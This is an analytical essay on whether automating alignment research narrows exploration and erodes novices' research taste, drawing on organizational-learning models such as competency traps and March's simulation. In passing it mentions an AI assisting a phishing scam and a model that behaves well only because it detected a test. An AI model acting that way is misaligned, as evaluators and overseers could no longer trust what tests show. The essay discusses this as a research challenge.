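# Does automating alignment research erode exploration and research taste?

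## What research taste is and why automation might affect it

Alignment research is the part of AI safety that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. It concerns a system's motives rather than its knowledge or morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the example of an AI that helps a scammer run a phishing attack, which is aligned with the scammer. The field is small. About 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, and about 600 did in 2025. Since then, AI systems have taken over most of the programming at leading AI companies and much of the experimenting. This could leave the field with a narrower set of ideas and deprive junior researchers of the practice they need to develop good judgment.

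Progress on some alignment problems can be measured with a score. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave one such problem to a group of agents, which were copies of its model Claude that could run code and work for hours on their own. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

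Most alignment questions have no such scale. A model that behaves well in a test may be well-behaved or may have detected the test, and researchers have no answer key to tell them which. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is fit to do safety research independently, and no agreement on what "good enough" would mean. Someone therefore has to judge which question is worth months of work and whether a result means what it seems to.

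### Research taste

Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than twenty papers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work inside), gave a detailed account of research taste in 2025. He defines it broadly, as the intuitions and judgment that guide a researcher through any open-ended decision where no procedure gives the right answer. The most visible of these decisions is which problem to work on. Others include whether an odd result deserves a week of attention, whether an experiment can distinguish between two hypotheses, and which claim from a set of messy findings is worth writing up.

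Nanda's account of research taste has four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or likely to waste time. A conceptual framework is the explicit knowledge that lets a researcher explain and sometimes overrule that feeling. In interpretability, it includes knowing how models work and what each technique can and cannot reveal. The strategic picture is a sense of which problems matter and what others have already tried. Conviction is believing in a direction enough to persist through setbacks. Nanda is wary of conviction because people tend to become confident long before their intuitions become correct. Seeing a few of their exciting ideas fail usually corrects the overconfidence.

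On this view, research taste depends partly on talent but mostly on learning, much as a neural network starts out performing badly and improves as it is trained on many varied examples. For a researcher, each example is a decision and its outcome. A novice can get more examples from a mentor by predicting the mentor's advice, hearing it, and working out why the two differ. Published papers also provide examples, although they are a biased sample.

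Examples of the most valuable kind are scarce. Feedback on tactical taste, or judgment about single experiments, arrives within hours or days, but feedback on strategic taste, or judgment about problems and directions, may take months or years. Someone who designs three experiments a week sees about 150 outcomes in a year, while someone who picks two problems a year sees two. Nanda therefore advises beginners to master the skills with fast feedback first and to rely on mentors for strategic judgment. This account rests on one supervisor's experience in a subfield where experiments are unusually quick, not on measurement. But it implies that automation would have to change the number of examples, their variety, or who makes the decisions to affect taste.

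### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, lists a share above 90% for September, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the May figure counted only production code. Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more with scripts and experimental code included.

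Output per engineer also rose, to eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45 times in the third. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, and that caution must apply even more to the later figure.

More broadly, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers research and development as a whole, using about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records to rate how much of each kind of work AI performs. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means roughly that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and none of it ran with full autonomy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*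 (2026). Claude also did the rating, which is a reason to trust the trend more than the level.

Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. The company says humans have the advantage "for now" in the taste and judgment needed to pick problems that matter, decide which results to trust, and recognize when to abandon an approach. It expects that these gaps may close too, and a test of models on the next research step gives this some early support.

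OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and agents could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that follows from it. Stronger evidence is that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Earlier that year, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also would not yet let AI "take the reins and design the whole thing," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

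The available figure for Google covers the whole company. AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) predicts that validating AI-generated research ideas will become the bottleneck, so it too expects judging to become scarcer than doing.

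METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The public evidence for acceleration is therefore strongest for work that a machine can score, and alignment research has less of that work than most of AI.

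### Two claims

Automating alignment research might lead the field as a whole to explore fewer ideas, and it might lead individual novices to develop weaker judgment. Either could happen without the other.

Exploration means trying approaches of uncertain value in the hope of finding better ones. Exploitation means refining and using approaches that already work. An alignment team exploits when it makes an existing monitor more accurate, and explores when it tests a new way of detecting deception that may not work. A field needs both, but exploitation brings rewards sooner and more reliably, which is why the organizational theorists James March and Daniel Levinthal expected exploration to lose out. Automation could favor exploitation further. Agents are strongest where the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance, so such questions become easier to answer relative to others, and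 a researcher who has to deliver results has a reason to prefer them. Many researchers also now take suggestions from the same few models. However, Anthropic reports an explosion of new ideas and initiatives among its staff, far more than it has the capacity to pursue. Those ideas could still be variations on a few, and the company gives no measure of their variety.

The claim about novices starts from how people have usually learned the job. At Anthropic, employees begin by executing tasks that someone else has specified. Later they receive a goal and design the approach themselves, and only at the most senior levels do they decide which problems are worth working on. Claude now does much of the work that employees used to start with. Junior hires also fell from 27% of technical hires at the beginning of 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of the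 company's employment study. The study itself, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark explains the preference for experienced people by saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before." The company therefore wants more taste while hiring relatively fewer people who have yet to develop it. These figures cover technical staff in general rather than alignment researchers, and they don't measure how well new hires are trained.

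The novices who do get in may also have less contact with senior researchers. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with a failing experiment. Attendance dropped during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined. OpenAI reasonably sees this as easing a bottleneck, but a researcher who asks an experienced colleague for help with a script can also hear how that colleague thinks about the experiment. One Anthropic employee called each such request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration."

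Exploration and research taste could decline independently. Well-trained researchers could still crowd into the same few topics because those topics offer funding, computing power and quick results. Conversely, a generation of novices could learn very little while senior researchers, each directing dozens of agents, explored more widely than ever. In that case, the field would notice the novices' lack of research taste only when the senior researchers left.

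Narrower exploration and weaker research taste could also cause each other. Researchers develop taste from varied examples, so a novice in a narrow field learns which version of the standard method works best but little about when to abandon it. A researcher with a thin conceptual framework, in turn, has little basis for rejecting a model's suggestions or defending an unfashionable project to doubtful colleagues. After some years, that researcher is choosing problems for other people and mentoring new researchers.

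### The case that automation speeds up learning

An equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion. If researchers develop taste by making decisions and seeing the outcomes, and slow experiments have kept outcomes scarce, then faster experiments should help them develop it faster. One Anthropic employee estimates a roughly tenfold gain in implementing, testing and evaluating ideas. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

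The gain could extend to strategic taste, where the shortage is worst. Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes six months of coding and running experiments and three months of thinking, discussing and writing. A novice completes four such projects in three years. If agents make the coding and experiments ten times faster, each project takes 3.6 months and the novice completes ten. That gives the novice only two and a half times as many lessons about choosing a project, because the other three months do not shrink. Faster coding also will not bring some answers sooner, such as whether a safety method still works on the next generation of models.

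Exploration could benefit in the same way. When a test takes an afternoon instead of a month, a researcher is freer to try an idea that will probably fail. Anthropic says its staff already use Claude for work that would not otherwise have happened, including exploratory tools. A less optimistic possibility, raised in the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR on Anthropic's code figures, is that teams may be testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones only about as often as before. Even that would be useful to a learner, because failed ideas correct misplaced confidence.

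Automation might also let novices make important research decisions, and so practice taste, sooner than earlier generations could. A beginner who would once have spent the first year debugging can now direct several agents, and has to decide every day what they should try next and whether to trust their results.

Whether automation helps novices develop research taste depends on who makes the decisions. To learn more from each result, Nanda advises writing down a prediction beforehand and working out afterwards what went wrong. A novice who does this with ten experiments a week should improve faster than one who does it with a single experiment. If the agent picks the experiments, runs them and explains the outcomes, the novice sees ten results without testing their own judgment. The interventions OpenAI recorded in its longer tasks are decisions a novice could learn from, with feedback the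 same day, but the company's figures cover its whole research organization without separating first-year staff from project leaders.

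## Why organizations keep doing what they already do well

An organization can stop exploring without anyone deciding that it should. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers studying organizational learning (how firms and agencies change their habits in response to experience) explained how this happens. They assumed only that people do more of what has worked and get better at what they practice.

### The competency trap

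Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organizations as bundles of routines, which are the rules, procedures, technologies and beliefs that guide what people do and outlast the people who first adopted them. An organization learns which routines to use while its members become more skilled at the ones they are using. For example, a company choosing between software systems already has staff who know the current system well, so the results it compares reflect its skill with each system as well as the systems themselves.

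Specializing in this way is an advantage if the organization happens to specialize in the best routine. A competency trap occurs when good results with an inferior routine lead people to use it more, so they never practice a better one enough to benefit from it. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) gives the example of Ford, which spent years reducing the cost of the Model T. Switching to the Model A was then so hard that Ford had to close its factory for a long time.

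New approaches have slow and uncertain returns, and March (1991) points out in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that those returns often go to a different part of the organization from the one that took the risk. The paper is best known for a simulation of how an organization and its members learn from each other, but its argument about traps rests on a simpler relationship, that performance depends on both an activity's potential and the organization's present competence at it.

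An alignment team that has spent two years building monitors that read a model's written reasoning can probably build another usable one in a week. Its first attempt to detect deception from the model's internal activity will probably perform worse, even if that approach would work better after equal practice.

### A worked example

Suppose performance equals potential times competence. The familiar method, A, has a potential of 10, and the team's competence at it is 0.9, so its performance is 9 in every period. The new method, B, has a potential of 15, but the team's competence at it starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1 with each use, up to a maximum of 1.0.

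| Period | A pays | B pays | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.5 | 18 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 10.5 | 36 | 33 |
| 5 | 9 | 12 | 45 | 45 |

Switching to B breaks even after five periods. After ten, B has yielded 118.5 and A has yielded 90. But a team that looks one period ahead compares 6 with 9 and stays with A. Competence at B rises only with use, so the team faces the same comparison in the next period and never switches. A manager who expects to change jobs within five periods has no reason to switch either. Levinthal and March note that rapid turnover among decision makers makes distant returns count for less.

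Levitt and March identify two conditions that weaken the trap. One is a large difference in potential. In the example, if B had a potential of 25, it would yield 10 on first use and the team would switch at once. The other is fast learning within the new routine. If competence at B rose by 0.3 with each use, B would be ahead in total by the third period.

AI can change these numbers in several ways:

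- If AI multiplies the output of both methods by 4, A pays 36 and B pays 24, 30, 36, 42 and 48. Switching still breaks even after five periods, and a team that looks one period ahead still refuses.
- If AI multiplies A by 4 and B by only 1.5, B can never pay more than 22.5 against A's 36, so it never catches up.
- If AI raises the team's starting competence at B to 0.7, B pays 10.5 on first use and the trap disappears.

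The effect therefore depends on whether AI helps familiar, scorable work more than new work. If AI makes A 50% more productive and leaves B unchanged, switching takes 21 periods to break even instead of five. If AI's multiplier for A is more than five-thirds of its multiplier for B, switching never breaks even.

In that last case, staying with A is the right decision unless the payoffs leave out something that matters, as when A raises a test score without revealing whether the model has recognized the test. Staying with A can also become a mistake later, if AI gets good at B's kind of work and nobody on the team understands B well enough to direct it.

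AI might also shorten each use without changing its return. If a use takes a week instead of a month, switching breaks even after five weeks. A manager who compares the methods monthly then sees four uses of each, totaling 33 for B and 36 for the other method. B's shortfall shrinks from a third to a twelfth, which makes an experiment with B much easier to defend.

These numbers are invented. The theory describes a mechanism and the conditions under which it operates, but not how large the effect would be in a safety team. Estimating that would require measuring how much agents speed up established and unfamiliar methods, how quickly researchers improve at each, and how long managers wait before judging a new direction. An untried method's potential is even harder to measure, because a team can discover that potential only by practicing the method. Evidence that agents do best on tasks with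 clear scores suggests that they favor A. But in the same laboratory, an agent can also raise a researcher's starting competence at B by providing working code and a competent explanation on the first day in an unfamiliar subfield.

### Bad first results

The team in the example knows how B will improve, and its only mistake is not looking far enough ahead. Real teams have to estimate a method's value from its results, which creates a further bias, strongest against risky and novel methods. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. If early luck makes a method look better than it is, a team keeps using it and later results correct the mistake, but if early bad luck makes it look worse, the team stops using it and gets no further results that could correct the estimate.

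Suppose a new method is worth 10 on average, but each trial yields either 4 or 16 with equal probability, while the established method always yields 9. A team that judges the new method on one trial rejects it half the time. If it averages ten trials, it still rejects the better method 38% of the time. With 100 trials, the figure falls to about 4%. Agents that reduce the time and effort each trial takes could correct much of this bias in small experiments. They offer less help with a research direction that takes a year to test once.

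In *Revisiting the competency trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) showed that this bias persists even in a rational learner who plans ahead and balances exploration and exploitation optimally. When options have the same expected value, but some start well and decline with practice while others start badly and improve, the learner comes to prefer those that start well. The cause is the same asymmetry: the learner corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. They conclude that even optimally designed selection systems will disadvantage late bloomers. In a laboratory, this could apply to junior researchers as well as to methods, if managers decide whom to keep from a few early projects.

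Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even when people use a disliked option less often instead of abandoning it completely. It also affects learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, most of whom end up underestimating an option's expected value. A manager can therefore make sensible decisions throughout and still underrate the methods the team rarely tries.

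### Three forms of myopia

Levinthal and March use "myopia" for a wider set of side effects of learning. Learning improves performance on present tasks, but it also leads people to overlook the long run, distant places and failures.

Focusing on existing strengths hurts an organization in the long run because it often has to acquire knowledge before it can specify what it will need. By the time a problem arrives, there may be too little time to learn how to solve it, so the organization has to maintain skills it might need. Skills with an immediate use are easier to justify than broader skills, which are rarely useful soon. Methods for supervising AI systems much more capable than today's are among these broader skills, and nobody can fully test them until such systems exist.

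Levinthal and March use "distant places" to mean the larger system that an organization belongs to. Successful ideas spread to everyone, but only the explorer loses when an idea fails. Each organization may therefore do best by waiting for others to explore and copying what works, but if all of them wait, there is nothing to copy. Laboratories that publish their alignment research face this problem. Doing research also makes an organization better at understanding other people's discoveries, which partly offsets the incentive to wait. Exploration is therefore worth more when others explore too, so a field can settle at either a high or a low level of exploration.

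Competent people fail less often, which makes failure easier to overlook. They also tend to credit their successes to ability, and organizations promote people who have succeeded, including those who were lucky. The resulting confidence can be badly wrong about rare events. In Levinthal and March's examples, nuclear safety engineers overestimate their ability to prevent a disaster because most never experience one, while scientists underestimate their chance of making a major discovery because most never make one.

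Alignment researchers try both to prevent rare catastrophes and to find rare breakthroughs. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a safety method works, and a few years without a breakthrough are weak evidence that an unusual direction is hopeless. Agents could make researchers more likely to trust a safety method too much because it hasn't failed yet. A researcher whose agents complete dozens of well-defined tasks a week sees many successes, and may carry that confidence over to questions where nobody can score the answer. Failed ideas can correct that overconfidence only if the researcher recognizes that they failed.

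### Learning substitution

Levinthal and March describe a principle of learning substitution: when one part of a system adapts quickly, the other parts are under less pressure to adapt. For example, if two cars are on a collision course, the driver who swerves first relieves the other of the need to react. The part that adapts quickly also gains practice, while the adaptive skills of the slower parts may decay, so the division of labor becomes more fixed over time.

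Successful adaptation at one level of an organization can also reduce the pressure to learn at another. When the US military budget is cut, a weapons manufacturer's sales managers may find new customers abroad. Their success makes the company's directors feel less need to ask whether it should make something else. Levinthal and March regard such specialization as normally sensible, but it does damage later, when circumstances require a kind of learning that the organization has stopped practicing.

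AI agents learn very quickly within a single experiment. When a run fails, an agent can change the data, the settings or the code until it gets a usable result. These repairs then take the place of reconsidering the experiment, whereas a researcher who had to make them by hand would have had several chances to wonder whether the experiment could answer the question at all.

A good reply to this is that a researcher who spends less time on repairs has more time to think about direction, and might use it. But learning substitution concerns the pressure to question a project, and the researcher would also face fewer setbacks that force the question. The theory can't settle whether the extra time or the reduced pressure matters more.

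Levinthal and March also apply the principle to complaints, using an argument by the economist Albert Hirschman. Dissatisfied members of an organization can leave or try to fix what is wrong. Either may solve their own problem, but the organization improves only if they stay and complain. Similarly, when researchers take their questions to an agent instead of a colleague's office hours, they get answers, but senior researchers may no longer hear which methods confuse people or keep breaking. *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, from the McCombs School of Business, argues that AI's benefits to individual workers are easy to see, while a team's declining ability to coach and coordinate is largely invisible.

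### The failure trap

Organizations can also explore too much. In the failure trap, an organization tries a new idea, gets poor results, replaces the idea with another, and gets poor results again. Levinthal and March give three reasons: most new ideas are bad, even good ones perform poorly until people have practiced them, and people lower their expectations more slowly than they raise them. In the worked example, if a team tried B for one period, got 6 instead of 9, and switched to a method C with the same starting competence, it would get 6 again. It could repeat this indefinitely, even if every method it dropped was better than A.

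Automation could also encourage teams to switch methods frequently. If agents can set up a new method in an afternoon, a team loses little by abandoning the last one. New AI models also come out every few months, and each gives teams a reason to start something else.

How much a team should explore depends on how well it can judge what it finds. *Cautious Exploitation*, a simulation study in the journal *Organization Science*, distinguishes problems of discovery from problems of evaluation. Edison's search for a light-bulb filament was a problem of discovery, because there were many candidates but each one clearly worked or failed. An early driverless-car project was largely a problem of evaluation, because a disappointing result could mean either that the approach was wrong or just that the test had gone badly.

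The study simulated organizations choosing repeatedly among 100 options. When each choice revealed an option's true value, a moderate amount of deliberate exploration worked best, as the usual advice suggests. When the feedback was noisy, the best organizations always chose the option they rated highest but changed their ratings slowly, so they left a good option only after a series of bad results. Changing ratings faster helped only slightly, even when the options' values changed often.

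Alignment contains both kinds of problem. A task that a machine can score resembles the search for a filament, and agents can explore it widely. Determining whether a model's good behavior is genuine is a problem of evaluation. On such problems, telling researchers to explore more could make them drop promising approaches too soon. They may need to stay with each approach longer. Experiments that are easy to run could help them do so by supplying more evidence, or tempt them to switch by making alternatives easier to start.

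When a reward comes only after many steps, always choosing the option that looks best can be a mistake. In *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation*, Fang and Levinthal (2009) compare such problems to a Rubik's Cube. Beginners try to complete one side, but experts know that this may take them further from the solution. In their simulation, an organization made ten yes-or-no choices, changing one at a time. Only two of the 1,024 possible combinations produced a reward, and one reward was much larger than the other. The organizations gradually learned which moves led toward a reward, but their knowledge remained incomplete. Those that always made the move they rated highest did worse on average than those that sometimes made another, even in the short run. A research project also consists of many steps whose value becomes clear at the end, so occasional departures from the obvious next step may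 be useful even when nobody is trying to learn from them.

### Applying the theory to machine learning and AI

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, applied this literature to firms that let statistical models make decisions. People in different parts of a firm develop different ways of doing a task and some understanding of why each works. A model trained on past decisions replaces these with a single statistical rule. Balasubramanian and colleagues propose that firms will therefore have less varied routines and less knowledge of causes and context, which would worsen the myopia of learning. Balasubramanian (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning*, gives the example of hiring. A model can pick five candidates from 100 applications in seconds, but may pass over an excellent candidate who does not resemble past successes.

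This is a theoretical proposal, not a test, and Balasubramanian acknowledges that it did not consider generative AI. That omission matters because a language model can suggest approaches its user has never tried. *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026) argues that generative AI has shifted firms' use of AI from exploitation toward exploration by letting them build prototypes and run simulations at scale. But firms that are able to explore more may still fall into the competency trap if they choose a familiar method because it has also become cheaper.

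*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that scientists face that choice. If AI mainly speeds up work within existing frameworks, each framework becomes more productive and scientists give up more by leaving it. The essay asserts that most AI for science does this without giving a count, which would strengthen the argument.

Companies can also create a competency trap through their agents' instructions. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes giving coding agents files that record an organization's proven procedures, and warns that an organization with files for most tasks may fall into this trap. The proposal offers some protection, because agents fall back on general reasoning where no file exists and staff can add new files from experience. But competency traps form around established practices, where the fallback doesn't apply.

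Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, gives the most explicit account of how the effect could go either way. The model tracks adaptive capacity, *z*, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. People maintain it through exploratory work, *s*, which AI use, *a*, can reduce or increase. With Battu's illustrative values for AI that replaces exploration, the equations are:

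*s* = 0.85 − 0.6*a*

rate of change of *z* = 4*sz*²(1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*)*z*

The first term on the right of the second equation is the capacity people build by exploring, and the second term is the capacity they lose through routine work. Without AI, capacity can hold steady at about 0.95. At an AI intensity of 0.5, the steady level is about 0.71. Above an intensity of roughly 0.58, no positive level is stable, and capacity declines toward zero. Battu also finds that capacity may not recover after the AI is removed. With these values, however, recovery fails only if the organization has already lost nearly all its capacity, falling below about 0.05.

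The squared *z* causes the collapse because it makes people with more capacity gain more from each hour of exploration. Battu justifies this assumption by the need for mentors, established routines and prior knowledge. If weak skills were the easiest to rebuild, recovery would be smooth. Research taste plausibly fits Battu's assumption, since novices depend on mentors for strategic judgment, but nobody has estimated these parameters for researchers. If AI increases exploration, for example by generating competing hypotheses for a person to assess, the effect reverses.

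The economists Caosun and Aral describe an augmentation trap, in which AI leaves workers worse off over their careers because the person who decides how much AI to use has a shorter horizon than they do, or ignores what their skills are worth to them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends this reasoning to whole cohorts. The manager sees lower wage costs, and the organization later has too few people who can adapt. In every version of the model without apprenticeship, the savings exceeded the measurable later cost by more than ten to one. *The Capability Transfer* argues that this ratio is not a reason to dismiss the problem, because much of the loss appears in no account that managers currently keep.

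Economists disagree about whether better AI pushes research toward novel or incremental work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that innovate by combining ideas from nearby or distant fields. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also speeds up competitors, so a breakthrough earns profits for a shorter time before something replaces it. Under some conditions, automating research first leads firms toward distant ideas and then, past a threshold, back toward incremental ones. Bazzichi and colleagues also summarize two models by Joshua Gans with the reverse order, in which moderately capable AI favors work in well-understood areas and only highly capable AI favors novel research. Gans varies how well AI can fill the gaps between existing pieces of knowledge, while Bazzichi and colleagues vary the share of research tasks AI performs and let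 competition respond. Safety researchers do not usually earn monopoly profits, but they may feel a similar pressure if a rival's agents could publish first or a new AI model could make their finding obsolete.

A large enough change in circumstances can break a competency trap. Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, simulated 100 firms that each made 48 interdependent yes-or-no decisions over 400 rounds and could adopt practices that recurred among the leading firms. In runs where the value of every decision changed halfway through, at least 98% of firms could again improve by making small changes. But fewer than one in twelve shared practices lost its support among the leading firms, even though the practices had become less useful as a set of alternatives to choose from. A new generation of AI models could have the same effect on alignment research, and the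 number of laboratories using a safety test would then be poor evidence that the test still works.

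## What happens when everyone learns from the same source

A team that learns only from its own results can fall into a competency trap. Researchers also learn from shared sources, such as a laboratory's guidelines, a field's textbooks and, increasingly, an AI model. If the source is more accurate than the average researcher, each researcher gains by adopting its answers, but a simulation in March's 1991 paper shows how the group can end up knowing less.

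### March's simulation

The model represents reality as a list of 30 questions, which March calls dimensions. The right answer to each is 1 or −1, with equal probability. Fifty people start with random beliefs about every question, which can be 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The average person is therefore right about ten questions, wrong about ten and undecided about ten. The organization also has a code, the set of beliefs it teaches its members, which starts at 0 on every question.

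Two kinds of learning take place in each period:

- People learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion and a person's belief differs from it, the person switches to the code's answer with probability *p*₁.
- The code learns from the best-informed people, those who are right about more questions than the code is. If most of this group disagree with the code on a question, the code keeps its answer with probability (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *k* is the number who disagree with it minus the number who agree. With *p*₂ at 0.5 and *k* at 3, the code switches to the majority view 87.5% of the time.

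Nobody in the model tests a belief against reality. Reality matters only because it determines who counts as well informed. The code copies the well-informed people's mistakes along with their knowledge, and everyone else then copies the code.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. The people and the code always ended up agreeing on every question, after which nothing changed. When people adopted the code faster, they reached agreement sooner but knew less. Organizations learned by far the most when people adopted the code slowly (low *p*₁) and the code learned from them quickly (high *p*₂). When people adopted the code quickly, organizations learned more if the code learned slowly, probably because a fast-learning code settled on early opinions that everyone then copied.

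Slow adoption helps because the code can correct a mistake only while some well-informed people still disagree with it. About 17 of the 50 people start with the right answer to any given question. The code keeps changing in the full simulation, but suppose for simplicity that it has the wrong answer and keeps it. With *p*₁ at 0.9, only 1% of disagreements remain after two periods, so usually nobody who knew the right answer still believes it. With *p*₁ at 0.1, 81% remain after two periods, leaving thirteen or fourteen people with the right answer, and about 35% remain after ten, leaving about six.

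*Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) derived equations for a simpler version of the model, whose results agreed well with simulations. This agreement makes it less likely that the simulation results came from a programming error or a lucky set of runs, but it doesn't show that real organizations learn this way.

### Slow learners and newcomers

March also simulated organizations in which some people had a *p*₁ of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. At any given average rate, a mixed organization ended up knowing more than one in which everyone learned at that rate. Slow learners contributed most of the improvement because they still held beliefs that the code lacked, but fast learners benefited most because they soon adopted whatever the code had gained. So no individual had a reason to learn slowly, even though the whole organization benefited when some people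 did.

A researcher who works on a problem for a week before asking an AI model about it resembles one of March's slow learners. Colleagues may gain an independent view, but the researcher produces less that week. A laboratory that rewards individual output will tend to discourage working this way.

Newcomers are another source of disagreement. In this version, each person leaves with probability *p*₃ per period, and someone with random beliefs replaces them. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, so turnover lowers the average person's knowledge. But when *p*₁ was high, moderate turnover improved the code's knowledge after 20 periods. Experienced members knew more, but the code already contained most of what they knew. Newcomers disagreed with the code more often and were occasionally right. When *p*₁ was low, turnover only did harm, because people left before they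 had learned much.

Turnover matters more when reality changes. March gave each right answer a 2% chance of flipping in every period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than chance, because an organization in complete agreement has no way to correct itself. Replacing about 10% of the members each period kept the code's knowledge at a moderate level. If everyone agrees on a set of answers that is 90% right and nobody is replaced, the 2% flip rate leaves the set about 70% right after 17 periods and 55% right after 50.

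Each new generation of AI models can change some of the right answers in alignment research, so a laboratory can benefit from newcomers who disagree with its habits. An experienced recruit from another field can also disagree, and is more likely than a junior one to be right, so Anthropic's falling share of junior hires isn't necessarily worrying. In March's simulation, newcomers help because they haven't already learned from the code. March warns that turnover would be much less useful if recruits' beliefs were already close to the code. A graduate who learned the subject mainly by asking questions of the AI model that the laboratory uses could be such a recruit.

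### The average result and the best one

A second model in March's paper concerns competition for first place. Against one rival, only an organization's average performance matters. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, because the winner is likely to have an unusually good result. March suggested that computers would often improve the reliability of decisions faster than their quality. This would help an organization avoid coming last but could reduce its chance of coming first. For the same reason, the best of several independent projects may beat one coordinated effort, even if the projects' average result is lower.

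Suppose 20 independent alignment projects produce results whose quality is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best result will score about 1.87 on average. If advice from a shared AI model raises the average to 0.5 but halves the standard deviation, the best result will score only about 1.43 on average. With three projects or fewer, the advice would raise the expected best score as well as the average.

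The advice has made things worse if the field needs one breakthrough, but it has helped if the field needs to avoid relying on a bad safety method, because the worst project improves from −1.87 to −0.43. But this calculation assumes that the projects' errors remain independent. The smaller spread gives no protection if all 20 teams take the same mistaken assumption from the model.

### How far an AI model resembles March's code

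An AI model condenses what many people have written, and on most subjects its answers are better than the average user's. Companies train later versions partly on text and code that people produced with help from earlier ones. Ghafouri (2025) argues in *A Theory of Information, Variation* that as people defer more to AI, their knowledge passes through a central mechanism that reduces variation and pulls it toward the average. Ghafouri regards this as only the first stage of a more complex process. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) identifies a common prediction in this literature that researchers' analytical choices become more correlated as they rely more on the same model.

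The instruction files that companies write for their agents are even closer to March's code, because staff add to them from experience and the agents follow them. *Knowledge Activation* proposes giving agents more autonomy on low-risk actions, which would preserve some variation where a failure does little harm.

A shared model is more worrying than March's code, partly because each organization in March's theory has its own code. An organization whose members all agree can therefore still hire someone who learned elsewhere. If rival laboratories, universities and nonprofits all consult the same model, there are fewer places to find people who learned something different. Competition between AI companies limits this problem because people can use different models, but those models learn from much of the same public text.

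An AI model also differs from March's code on questions where the organization has no view. On those questions the code is at 0 and doesn't change people's beliefs, so they stay varied until the code is no longer 0. An AI model will usually give an answer anyway, so it can make researchers' opinions more alike on open questions, where alignment research most needs them to differ.

March's code also learns only from people who are right more often than it is. AI companies can select training examples in a similar way when a machine can score the answers. They can't do this for the question of whether a model's good behavior is genuine, so training may favor the views people express most often or human raters find most convincing. If March's code had copied the majority view among all members, it would have had no systematic way to improve, because their initial beliefs were random.

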